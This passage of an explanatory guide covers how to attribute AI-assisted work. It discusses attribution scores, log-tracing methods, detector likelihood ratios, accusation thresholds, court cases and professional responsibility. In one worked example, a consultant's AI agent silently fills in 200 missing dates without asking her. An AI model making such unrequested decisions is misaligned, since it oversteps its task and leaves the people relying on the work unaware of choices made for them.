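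*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) has a similar result about messages sent to a language model. If either of two sources could have produced a transcript, nobody can tell from the transcript alone which one did, but a tag verified with a secret key can identify the source. Such a tag could show which program or account sent the consultant's prompt, but not whether she had pasted the chatbot's outline into that program.

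The proof is about the worst case, so it doesn't rule out estimates that are good on average. Suppose 100 consultants hand in similar prompts, and 95 of them wrote their own and each contributed 80% of the findings in their own work. The other five pasted everything from a chatbot. An estimate of 80% for everyone would be wrong by only four points on average, which may be good enough for a survey of the profession. But it would be wrong by 80 points for five people, and nobody could tell from the prompts which five. The proof also doesn't rule out detectors that work where human and AI writing differ.

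The limit also holds only if both histories fit the evidence. Session logs can rule out some histories, and the guaranteed error shrinks if the remaining ones give the person similar shares.

### Reporting a score

Amin and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports such a score name the text, the prompt and the scoring model. The report should also specify whether the score measures how predictable the text is, how much of its meaning the person supplied, or who did the work.

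They also recommend running the context-swap audit before adopting a score, and publishing how much each passage contributes to the result. A reviewer could then see that most of the consultant's credit came from pipe numbers. Deleting codes and numbers before scoring isn't a good remedy, because names and quotations have the same effect, and deletion would also remove real measurements a person had contributed.

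For a claim about one person's work, they want evidence of how the work was made, and they say a score based only on a prompt and a text shouldn't decide the matter. Anyone who uses such scores to judge people should get their informed consent, let them appeal, and check the error rates for different languages and communities.

For the consultant, a careful finding might read: "The saved prompt reduces this report's surprisal under Llama-3.1-8B by 60%. Two-thirds of the reduction comes from pipe numbers the client supplied. The score does not show who composed the prompt."

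## Tracing who supplied the ideas and decisions

An examiner could know who typed every word of the prompt and the report without knowing whose ideas they contain. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* opens with two students. One types every word of an essay after a chatbot has proposed its central thesis and restructured its key paragraphs. The other dictates every goal and constraint over a hundred messages and has the chatbot type the essay. A detector would probably flag only the second student's essay, although that student contributed more of the argument.

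### Following goals through a conversation

The method in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, called CoTrace, works from the log of a conversation. It treats a goal as a desired outcome plus a set of requirements, each small enough to check separately. In the consultant's case, the outcome might be a ranked list of pipes, and one requirement might be to rank them by the likely cost of a burst. A language model analyses the log in four steps:

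1. It identifies the outcomes, splits each message into single actions, such as making a request or supplying code, and labels the actions that shape goals and those that carry them out.
2. It lists the requirements and records which action created, revised or deleted each one.
3. It judges whether earlier actions led to each requirement directly, indirectly or not at all.
4. It adds up these influences to estimate each party's share of the goal-shaping and of the execution.

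Suppose the agent had asked the consultant whether to rank pipes by age or by likely cost, and she had chosen cost. She would have created the requirement, but CoTrace would also record indirect influence from the agent, because the agent's question offered her that option.

The researchers applied CoTrace to 638 conversations with commercial chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Depending on the task, people did 75% to 89% of the goal-shaping, while the models did at least 96% of the execution. The models' share of the goal-shaping grew as goals became more specific, and in data analysis they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. In simulations where a model played the user, giving the assistant only loose directions raised its share of the requirements from 31% to 70%.

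Manual checks found the model's labels more than 90% accurate, but CoTrace can count only what appears in the log as a requirement. In another simulation, assistants introduced 43% of the requirements when they had to send a message before using a tool, and 25% when they could act without one. The researchers think the messages gave assistants more chances to propose things. The assistants that didn't have to send messages may also have made decisions that never appeared as requirements. The consultant's agent filled in 200 missing dates without asking her, and CoTrace could easily miss that decision. An examiner should therefore look for decisions in the agent's code as well as in the conversation.

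The researchers also asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and assess two students' logs, first without CoTrace and then with it. With CoTrace, the assistants revised their estimates of how much a student had relied on AI in three of the four cases. They saw broadly similar patterns of AI use, but one gave a student's assignment 0 and the other left the score at 100. A more detailed log might not have brought their grades closer, because, as *When No One Owns the Judgment* argues, whether an AI contribution should reduce someone's credit depends on the norms of the setting.

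### Measuring what a model could have guessed

Sharma and colleagues propose a method called Value Over Language Model (VOLM), which needs no log, only the finished text and a description of the task, such as a news article and its headline. The score is the share of the content that must be removed before the rest is no more surprising than what a model would write from the headline alone.

Suppose an article contains 20 facts. The model writes its own article from the same headline, and the program lists the facts in both. The model then rewrites each article from its list, which reduces the effect of the original author's style. The program measures how hard the rewrites are to predict for a model given only the headline. It deletes facts from the original article's list and repeats the comparison until a statistical test no longer finds that article's rewrites harder to predict. If six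 of the 20 facts remain, the score is 1 − 6/20, or 0.7.

Using Llama-3.1-8B on 100 human-written news articles, Sharma and colleagues found a median score of 0.7. Articles that Llama wrote from the same headlines had a median of 0. Translating the human articles into German or Korean and back hardly changed the pattern, which is the expected result if the method measures content. However, texts by another model scored between the human articles and Llama's own, as did Llama texts disguised by a paraphrasing program. Scores for individual articles were also unstable. When the researchers deleted facts in a different order, the new ranking of the human articles correlated only weakly with the original (0.27).

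VOLM also measures how hard the content is to guess, which doesn't always show who supplied it. No model could have predicted from the task description that this company's pipes burst most often in clay, so that finding would raise the score of the consultant's report, even though the agent made it. Her decision to rank pipes by cost might add nothing to the score, because a model could easily suggest the same thing. Sharma and colleagues say that nobody should use a score as proof of authorship or to penalise a writer.

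IdeaLens, by Rajendhran and colleagues, trains a classifier to detect ideas that came from AI directly. Sharma and colleagues object that its training labels came from Pangram, a detector that recognises AI style and sources rather than the origin of ideas.

### Which contributions people credit

People don't always mean ideas when they talk about their contribution to a work. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) surveyed 155 employees of a large technology company. Each imagined writing something at work with help from either an AI system or a colleague, then chose how to divide the credit for different kinds of help. The scale ran from −3 (the participant is the sole author) through 0 (equal authorship) to 3 (the partner is the sole author).

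| What the partner did | Average if the partner was an AI | Average if the partner was a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Wrote about half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Turned the participant's notes into cohesive writing | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Wrote the full text | 2.05 | 2.70 |

Participants gave an AI less credit than a colleague for the same work, although the differences for new ideas and for turning notes into prose could be due to chance. They also gave more credit for turning notes into prose than for adding ideas. The cases were imagined ones at one company, and the questions presented the participant as the writer, which may have encouraged people to favour themselves.

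If the consultant says the report is hers and the agent "helped", she may be giving the agent less credit than she would give a junior colleague for the same work.

### How well makers remember

For *The AI Memory Gap*, 184 people proposed solutions to eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. They came up with five ideas for each problem, usually a few keywords long, and later wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for half the ideas and half the sentences, so sometimes the idea came from the chatbot and the sentence from the participant, or the reverse. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 unfamiliar ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether the idea, and then the wording, was their own or came with AI support. The table gives the chance of a correct answer, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

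| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 92% |
| AI | Participant | 38% | 79% |
| Participant | AI | 64% | 80% |
| AI | AI | 79% | 89% |

When participants had put an AI's idea into their own words, they wrongly claimed the idea as their own more than half the time. They also credited the AI with about a third of their own ideas when it had written the sentence. They rated their confidence in where the reworded AI ideas came from at about 80 out of 100, whether they were right or wrong. Many said they had used the writing style as a clue, so some of their answers were guesses from the text rather than memories.

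The consultant would probably remember a finding from weeks of talks with engineers better than these participants remembered a three-word idea. But a 20-page report involves hundreds of small choices, which she could easily misremember. Even if she is honest and confident, her account is therefore weak evidence of where a particular idea came from, especially if she or the agent worded the other's ideas.

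### Describing AI's part in research

Research is a hard case because much of the credit goes to whoever had the idea, and a correct proof looks the same whoever found it. Tian and Narayanan propose describing AI-assisted work in information theory with five separate scales. The numbers on these scales label different situations, so adding them up would be meaningless.

| What the scale describes | Levels |
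|---|---|
| Posing the problem | F-0: people posed it; F-1: AI changed its direction; F-2: AI originated it |
| Finding a solution | S-0: direct prompting; S-1: a sustained exchange; S-2: automated search or agents |
| Checking the reasoning | A-0: nobody has checked it completely; A-1: the authors or collaborators checked it; A-2: an independent expert did; A-3: a proof-checking program did |
| Checking the calculations | N-0: the proof needs none; N-1: ordinary numerical evidence; N-2: a rigorous certificate; N-3: a certificate that someone has independently reproduced or formally verified |
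| Explaining the result | T-0: AI wrote the account; T-1: the authors revised an AI draft; T-2: people led the writing |

Tian and Narayanan's examples include a result by Papailiopoulos on how much information can pass through a channel that loses some of the bits. Coding agents developed the arguments and drafted the manuscript. The calculations have rigorous certificates (N-2), but Papailiopoulos wrote that he did not fully understand the proof. Tian and Narayanan infer that nobody had completely checked the reasoning (A-0), so they treat the result as provisional. If Papailiopoulos later checked every step, only the rating for the reasoning would change, to A-1.

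The scales depend on what researchers disclose. Tian and Narayanan classified 24 results, and people had posed the problem in every one. For 11, the public accounts had too little detail about how the researchers had used AI to find the solution. For nine, it was unclear from the accounts who had checked the reasoning.

The scheme deliberately leaves out who originated every earlier idea the AI built on. Two disputes that began in September 2026 are about who originated such ideas.

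### Two disputes over credit

On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof, which about 10,000 AI agents found in 88 hours, shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been doing related, unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, they had developed this work partly with OpenAI's Codex. Live Science set out Buckmaster's complaint and OpenAI's replies in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

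Also in September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, but he did not allege deliberate copying (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). The New York Times published Anthropic's reply in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

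| Claim | Reply | Records that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work | OpenAI says it did not see the work | OpenAI's staff messages and instructions to the agents; the mathematicians' dated drafts and a list of people they told |
| The mathematicians' use of Codex may have influenced the result | OpenAI says Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced its model | The model's training data, with dates; a log of everything the agents retrieved |
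| The Copenhagen team had already shared the finding with Claude | Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biology team cannot access them | The team's dated chats; training records; a log of who opened the chats |
| People probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested | Anthropic's statement about transcripts does not address this | Every instruction people gave the agents; the candidates the agents rejected |

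Buckmaster complains that OpenAI heard of the work, while OpenAI denies seeing it. Both could be true, because a rumour that a certain method works can guide a search even if nobody has opened a draft. But Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that OpenAI also denies any ties to other research, and this broader denial does contradict Buckmaster.

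A computer has checked OpenAI's proof, but that shows only that the proof is correct. Comparing it with the mathematicians' drafts could help show where its ideas came from. If both contained the same arbitrary choice, such as an unusual function where many others would have worked, a common source would be more likely. Shared steps that any proof by that method needs would be weak evidence. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, as Terence Tao reported that month, but it came too late to show what they had in September.

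In the enzyme case, two groups searching similar databases could have found the same system independently. Even if the Copenhagen team's chats prove that it found the system first, they can't show that anyone at Anthropic, or the agents, used those chats. To show borrowing, an examiner needs evidence that the earlier work reached the people or agents behind the later work. OpenAI and Anthropic hold most of the records that could confirm this or rule it out, so outsiders would need their cooperation to settle either dispute.

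### Questioning the makers and comparing drafts

An examiner should interview the makers soon, and ask separately where each important idea came from and who put it into words. Records can then prompt their memory, as they did for some of the image editors studied by Sahni and colleagues. In a user study of CoTrace, nine of ten people said its analysis of their travel-planning chats helped them notice things they had missed. On average, participants lowered their rating of their own part in carrying out the work by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. The researchers caution that the scores on the screen may have influenced them.

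Questions about rejected suggestions are useful because the log can confirm the answers. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) argues that authorship depends on whether a person's own reasons shaped the work as it developed, and on whether the person could reject the system's default direction. The examiner could therefore ask the consultant when and why she rejected the agent's suggestions. Cao's argument is philosophical and doesn't show how well such questions work in practice.

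Asking a maker to explain or extend the work mainly tests understanding. The consultant might correctly predict which pipes would burst first in a district with no clay, even though the clay finding wasn't hers. Failing to answer is more informative, but it doesn't prove that the ideas came from elsewhere. In *The AI Memory Gap*, people failed to recognise about 12% of the items whose idea and sentence both came from AI, compared with about 2% of those they had produced alone. The paper also cites a small study in which people who wrote essays with a language model recalled less of their own text than people who wrote without one. Neither study tested whether an interviewer could identify borrowed ideas.

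Dated drafts can give firmer answers. If the consultant's notes from her meetings with the engineers contain four of the findings and predate her first session with the agent, those four did not come from the agent. They could still have come from another chatbot, so the examiner should also ask the engineers what they told her. If the clay finding appears in the agent's output before it appears in her notes, the agent is probably the source. She may have thought of it earlier without writing it down, but her instructions in the log might show whether she asked the agent to look at soil.

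## Combining the evidence and wording the finding

Suppose the consultant's session log is gone, and she says she wrote the report's section on clay soil herself. The examiner has a detector's result and the document's revision history. Neither is conclusive alone, but the examiner can combine them using likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one account than under another. Here the two accounts are that an AI drafted the section and that the consultant did.

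### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Consultants say they wrote 1,000 sections themselves, but an AI drafted 100 of them. Before the examiner looks at any evidence, the chance that an AI drafted a given section is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9.

The detector flags 80% of AI drafts and 2% of human ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 80/2, or 40. With 100 AI drafts and 900 human ones, the odds that a draft is AI-written are 1 to 9 before the detector is run. A flag raises them to 40 to 9, which is a probability of 40/49, or 82%. Counting gives the same answer, since the detector flags 80 AI drafts and 18 human ones, and 80 of those 98 flagged drafts is 82%.

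The revision history shows that the whole section was pasted in at once. Suppose this happens with 60% of AI drafts and with 5% of human drafts, because people sometimes paste from their own notes. The likelihood ratio is then 12, which raises the odds to 480 to 9 and the probability that AI drafted the section to 98%.

### Three common errors

**Counting similar detectors as independent.** Detectors trained on similar texts often make the same mistakes, so a second flag may add little evidence. Suppose a second detector with the same error rates also flags the section. If the two detectors made unrelated mistakes, it would be right to multiply by 40 again, which would raise the probability from 82% to 99.4% before considering the paste. But if the second detector flags 75 of the 80 AI drafts that the first one caught, and 15 of the 18 human sections that the first wrongly flagged, the probability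 rises only to 75/90, or 83%. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) includes an extreme example, chosen for the size of its effect, in which disguising one text moved the scores of both Pangram and GPTZero from 1 to 0.

Different kinds of evidence can overlap too. Consultants often paste in whole standard passages about soil, which may sound formulaic enough to trigger a detector. Suppose consultants had pasted 6 of the 18 wrongly flagged human sections. Among flagged sections, a large paste would then occur in 60% of AI drafts and 33% of human ones, so its likelihood ratio would be 1.8 instead of 12, and the final probability would be 89% instead of 98%. The evidence about the Warsaw *Girl in a Picture Frame* was more convincing because the poplar panel and the paint of the signature were separate facts.

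**Ignoring the starting probability.** A 2% false positive rate doesn't make a flagged section 98% likely to be an AI's. As in Schnell's example of 10,000 essays, the result depends on how common AI drafts are:

| Chance before the evidence | After the flag | After the flag and the paste |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29% | 83% |
| 10% | 82% | 98% |
| 60% | 98% | 99.9% |

The starting probability can be hard to choose. RTL Nieuws analysed hundreds of master's theses from twelve Dutch universities and concluded that a chatbot had written at least part of nearly 60% of them, according to Vox magazine's *RTL* (2026). But the chance that a chatbot wrote any one section would be lower, because a thesis counts even if a chatbot wrote only a small part of it.

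A detector's percentage can't replace this calculation. Schnell asks whether "98% AI-generated" means the probability that an AI generated the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the fraction of the text that looks like AI writing. Whatever the score means, the examiner needs to know how often human texts and AI texts each get it.

**Treating a missing watermark as proof of human work.** Suppose the examiner also runs a watermark test and finds nothing. She doesn't know which model the consultant might have used, so the test would find nothing in perhaps 70% of AI drafts and 99% of human ones. The likelihood ratio is 70/99, or 0.71, which lowers the probability of an AI draft only from 98% to 97%. The result would matter more if the consultant's own invoices showed that the consultant used a single model whose watermark the test misses in only 5% of drafts. The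 ratio would then be 5/99, and the probability would fall to 73%.

### When the work may be mixed

The calculation so far leaves out a likely possibility, which is that the consultant wrote a draft and an AI rewrote it. Adding this third account changes the answer, again with invented figures:

| Account | Chance before the evidence | Detector flags it | One large paste | Chance after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
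| AI drafted the section | 10% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Consultant drafted it, AI rewrote it | 20% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Consultant wrote it alone | 70% | 2% | 5% | under 1% |

To get the last column, the examiner multiplies the three figures in each row, then divides each product by the sum of the three products. It is now almost certain that an AI worked on the wording, but more likely than not that the consultant wrote the first draft. More detectors of the same kind would help little in distinguishing the first two accounts, while a dated draft in the consultant's own words would help much more.

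### How forensic scientists word their conclusions

Forensic scientists face the same problem with fibres, DNA and handwriting. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2015) recommends basing evaluations on a likelihood ratio. A presentation published by NIST, the US standards agency, describes the task as "assessing the value of the findings, not opining on the competing propositions".

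An examiner of AI-assisted work has good reasons not to state the probability that an AI wrote the section. To give a figure such as 98%, she has to choose a starting probability, which may depend on witnesses and explanations that only the disciplinary panel has heard. The panel might also count the revision history twice, without realising that her figure already includes it. Whether the consultant broke a rule is a separate question.

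In 1987 the forensic scientist Ian Evett suggested using words for different sizes of likelihood ratio. ENFSI and SWGDAM, a US working group on DNA analysis, have since published different versions:

| Likelihood ratio | Support according to ENFSI | Support according to SWGDAM |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Weak | Limited |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate | Limited |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong | Moderate |
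| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong | Moderate |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong | Strong |
| Over 1 million | Extremely strong | Very strong |

The detector's flag, with a ratio of 40, gives "moderate" support on one scale and "limited" on the other. SWGDAM probably sets higher limits because DNA evidence often produces ratios in the millions. *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory* (Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016) advises against replacing the ratio with words and recommends that everyone in a laboratory use the same scale.

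If the error rates are uncertain, the examiner can give a range. University of Dundee's *2.6 Communicating uncertainty* has an example in which fibres provide 10 to 100 times more support for one location than another. For the clay section, the examiner could write: "The flag and the paste are about 70 to 480 times more probable if an AI drafted this section than if the consultant wrote it alone. They do not show whether an AI drafted it or rewrote her draft." The lower figure allows for pasted standard text, and the higher treats the flag and the paste as independent.

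Readers often misread such a sentence to mean that AI drafting is 480 times more probable than human writing. If the starting probability of AI drafting were 10%, AI drafting would be about 53 times more probable.

### Graded wording for mixed work

A ratio is hard to use in a contract or a student's file, so a short label helps. The labels proposed here use the museums' distinction between joint work and uncertainty about who did the work. They describe only who produced the wording of a passage.

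| Finding | Closest museum label | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the consultant | Rembrandt | Records covering the whole passage, with drafts that develop in her words and an explanation for any large paste |
| Written by the consultant and an AI | Rembrandt and Workshop | A log or successive drafts showing words from each in the final text |
| Written by an AI under the consultant's direction | Rembrandt Workshop | A log of her instructions and the AI's output, and a final text that closely matches the output |
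| Probably written or rewritten by an AI | Attributed to | At least two kinds of evidence that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason, and a check of her explanation |
| Resembles AI writing | Style of | A detector result or a comparison of style |
| Undetermined | None | Too little evidence, or evidence that conflicts |

A very high detector score should not move a passage from "resembles AI writing" to "probably written or rewritten by an AI". The higher finding requires a different kind of evidence, such as the revision history. The clay section would qualify for it if the examiner had also ruled out that the consultant pasted the section from an old report.

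Ideas, decisions and checking each need their own line in the finding. A full finding on this section might read: "Wording: probably written or rewritten by an AI. Main idea: undetermined. Checking: the consultant recalculated 30 of 1,200 rows."

### Setting the threshold for an accusation

Suppose a school considers a false accusation 20 times as bad as a missed case, and *p* is the probability that a student broke the rules. The expected harm of accusing the student is 20(1 − *p*), and the expected harm of doing nothing is *p*. Accusing is better only if *p* is above 20/21, or about 95%, so a probability of 98% would be high enough but 89% would not. A "more likely than not" standard sets the threshold at 50%, which makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

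Schools can seldom calculate *p* for every essay, so many would find it easier to cap the false positive rate. They can run the detector on texts known to be written by people and set the cut-off so that only a chosen share of them score above it. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) uses 1% as its main cap and reports results for 5% and 0.5%.

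Even a 1% cap on the false-positive rate would allow up to 200 false flags a year at a university whose students wrote 20,000 essays a year without AI. If the university would accept only two, it would need a cap of 0.01%. To be 95% confident that a detector met that cap, the university would have to test it on about 30,000 essays written without AI and get no false flags.

The cap on false positives also has to apply to the rule the school uses. A school that acted on a flag from any of 23 independent detectors, each capped at 1%, would flag about 21% of human texts. Labels for mixed text can also raise the false positive rate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays from before ChatGPT and found that GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and less confident results counted as AI use.

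A formula can hide such a choice. Rajendhran and colleagues follow Pangram's technical report in counting a text as AI if its AI-written share plus half its AI-assisted share is at least 50%. A text that is entirely AI-assisted scores 50% and so counts as AI, even though an AI wrote none of its passages. A school that allows AI editing could not use that rule to accuse anyone.

False positive rates vary with genre, so an average can also hide a group at greater risk. If a detector wrongly flags about 0.5% of 900 human essays and 5.5% of 100 human engineering reports, its overall rate is 1%, but the engineering students are eleven times as likely as the essay writers to face a false accusation. The method in *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) gives no verdict when the evidence is weak, and the paper recommends against making decisions about a person from a short-text detector alone.

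### Accusations that ended up in court

In November 2024 a professor at Adelphi University in New York accused a first-year student, Orion Newby, of using AI to write a history essay. Turnitin had given the essay an AI score of 100%. Newby denied this, although the professor reported that he admitted using Grammarly, which can both correct and generate text. According to Newsday, the accusers also considered the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student. That was weak evidence, because a tutor from a university programme for autistic students had helped Newby with the essay.

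Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. After Adelphi found Newby responsible, the professor emailed him that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and encouraged him to contest the finding. The officer who issued the finding then rejected the appeal.

In January 2026 a judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. Her decision, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), gives four main reasons: the professor's email undermined the case, Adelphi had not let Newby consult an adviser of his choice, the officer had ignored the parents' detector results, and the same officer had decided the appeal. She did not rule on who wrote the essay. The conflicting detector scores couldn't settle that question, since nobody had compared the detectors' error rates.

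A Massachusetts case shows how other evidence can support a flag. In December 2023 Turnitin flagged parts of a script that two students at Hingham High School had written for a history project. Their teacher checked the revision history and found large pastes. One student had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while others in the class had spent seven to nine hours. The script also cited books that didn't exist. A school official said the student admitted copying text from Grammarly's AI into the script.

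The student's parents sued. Levenson (2024) refused to suspend the punishment while the case continued, concluding in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that school officials had not been hasty. The short editing time was fairly weak evidence by itself, because the student had a partner and could have written elsewhere. The invented books and the reported admission were much harder to explain innocently. The teacher had also used Draft Back, which the order lists as an AI detection tool. Draft Back records how students write a document, so it probably showed the same thing as the revision history.

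The highest education court in the Netherlands, the Council of State, requires proof of AI fraud "beyond reasonable doubt". Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court* describes how it applied this standard in three rulings in summer 2026. A Groningen student with false references in his bibliography said ChatGPT had added them when he asked it to reorganise the list. An earlier version without the errors supported his account. The university pointed to three more references in the text that were missing from the bibliography, but the judge searched online, found a suitable source for each, and cleared the student of fraud.

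A Maastricht student blamed similar errors on incomplete notes and a poor internet connection. She submitted the notes, but the judge couldn't find the errors in them and ruled against her. In both cases the court tested the student's explanation against a document.

Other panels require less proof. The University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student, Haishan Yang, after a panel decided that he had "more likely than not" used AI in an exam. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the panel relied on the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, as well as on irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistent testimony, but not on detector evidence. The Minnesota Court of Appeals found this evidence sufficient and noted that Yang had received months of notice and a full hearing. But graders can also misidentify AI writing, and expulsion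 is a severe penalty to impose at a 50% threshold.

### A working checklist

1. State which passage is in question, which kind of contribution, and which rule applies.
2. List the possible explanations, including AI editing, a tutor's help and reused text.
3. Ask for drafts, logs and the original file before anyone deletes them.
4. Find the error rates for similar texts, and set the threshold before running a test.
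5. Check whether two pieces of evidence could be wrong for the same reason.
6. Show the accused person all the evidence, including results in their favour, and allow time to reply with an adviser's help.
7. Test the person's explanation against drafts, notes or sources.
8. Report the strength of the evidence and its limits, and leave the verdict to someone else.
9. Send any appeal to a person who took no part in the first decision.

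## Deciding who answers for the work

Once the water company has the examiner's finding, it may still want to know who owns the report and who has to put things right if a main bursts because of it. Whoever made the work doesn't always own it or answer for it, though people often assume otherwise. The agent wrote most of the consultant's report, yet it owns none of it, and nobody can make it pay for the damage if a street floods. The consultant may own only some of the wording, but she answers for the whole report because she signed it.

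### The signer's responsibility

In professional work, whoever signs a document usually answers for everything in it, however much of it an AI produced. The client relied on that signature. An AI system can't repay a fee or lose a licence, so excusing the signer for the AI's mistakes would leave the client with nobody to turn to. This rule also works when nobody can establish who wrote what.

Deloitte Australia's report on the Targeted Compliance Framework is a good test because AI seems to have done a small share of the work but caused a lot of trouble. The framework penalises jobseekers who miss the conditions of their welfare payments. In December 2024 the government commissioned Deloitte to check whether the system behind it worked as intended. The report appeared in July 2025 and cost A$440,000, according to a news story that Willison (2025) quotes. In August a journalist passed on an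 academic's complaint that the report cited nonexistent works, including two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford.

Letters later released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that it had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case. It conceded that these uses had probably contributed to the errors, and that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI. The department demanded back the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price. Paoli (2025) reports in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. In an October apology, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for not following appropriate review processes.

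The department based its demand on the quality of the report and Deloitte's silence about how it had used AI, not on what percentage of the report an AI had written. Deloitte maintained that the corrections left its findings unchanged. That is plausible for the code analysis, but less obviously so for the legal material. According to the journalist's enquiry, the report had supported a principle of software design by citing an article that criticised strict welfare conditions, and correcting the article's title would not fix that.

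Courts have applied the same rule to hundreds of lawyers. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions where a court found or implied that someone relied on material an AI invented, usually a citation. The database held 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

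Charlotin logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. He credits better AI for most of the fall, but part of it may be due to cases that haven't been added yet. Subtracting those four figures from the total leaves 944 cases from earlier years, up from 712 just before 2026 began. He must have added more than 200 old cases since then, so the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

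The database includes cases in which no one was punished. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in October. Only 116 of these recorded a professional sanction and 158 a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. Another 885 US entries concerned people who represented themselves. For the UK, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists only 100 suspected or confirmed cases. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) relays a count of at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 alone that involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI.

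The database gives the AI tool as "implied" or "unidentified" in about four-fifths of its entries about US lawyers. Judges can usually deal with an invented citation without knowing which system produced it. On 4 December 2026, in *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court dealt with two without establishing that AI was involved. A lawyer admitted that two cases in her brief did not exist, but said she had not used generative AI to write that section. Because lawyers must verify their citations with or without AI, the court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. A tracker of AI failures listed the case anyway, as Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out. The totals above may also include some human errors.

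The person who answers for a document may not be the person most at fault. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules. Two received $3,000 sanctions. The third, a local lawyer who had been sent the brief at the last minute, took responsibility for its errors and was not fined. In a Georgia case listed by Charlotin, invented citations reached a trial judge's order. The state's Supreme Court vacated the order, but the prosecutor received the six-month ban on appearing before the court.

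The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. If a firm gives a junior engineer an hour to approve 600 lines of an agent's code, the client can still hold the firm responsible for all of it. But the firm would be wrong to discipline the engineer as if she had been given time to read it.

### Why the AI's share still matters

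Even if the signer answers for everything, it is useful to find out what the AI did. Deloitte's reviewers could do a better job once they knew that AI had filled in citations, because every reference then needed checking, including those no reader had complained about. The most useful thing the water company could learn about the consultant's report is that the agent chose how to fill in 200 missing dates, because the company would then know which rows to recalculate first.

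Courts also want to know where an error came from. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026, a US appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Vaquill quotes the court's advice that a lawyer who finds such an error should tell the court and the other side at once and "disclose its source". The judges added that they might have been more lenient if the lawyers had admitted using AI and apologised.

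Price is another reason to establish who did the work. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, says that a lawyer who charges by the hour may bill only for time actually spent. If an AI drafts a document after 15 minutes of instructions, the client pays for those 15 minutes and the time spent reviewing the draft. Fifteenth-century clients who paid extra for the master's own brushwork had a similar interest in who did what. This reason is weaker when the fee is fixed. The water company, for example, agreed to pay for a ranking of pipes and not for the consultant's hours.

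The share also matters when the work is used to judge someone's ability. If the company wants the consultant to lead next year's review, it needs to know whether she could have noticed the clay problem herself.

Some documents are flawed if the wrong person writes them, even if every fact is right. Bot Mutiny describes an English assault case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for the "most tear-jerking" victim personal statement, one that would achieve the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal did not change the four-year sentence but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. A personal statement is supposed to convey what the person thinks and feels, so nobody else can fix it by checking and signing it.

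### Who owns mixed work

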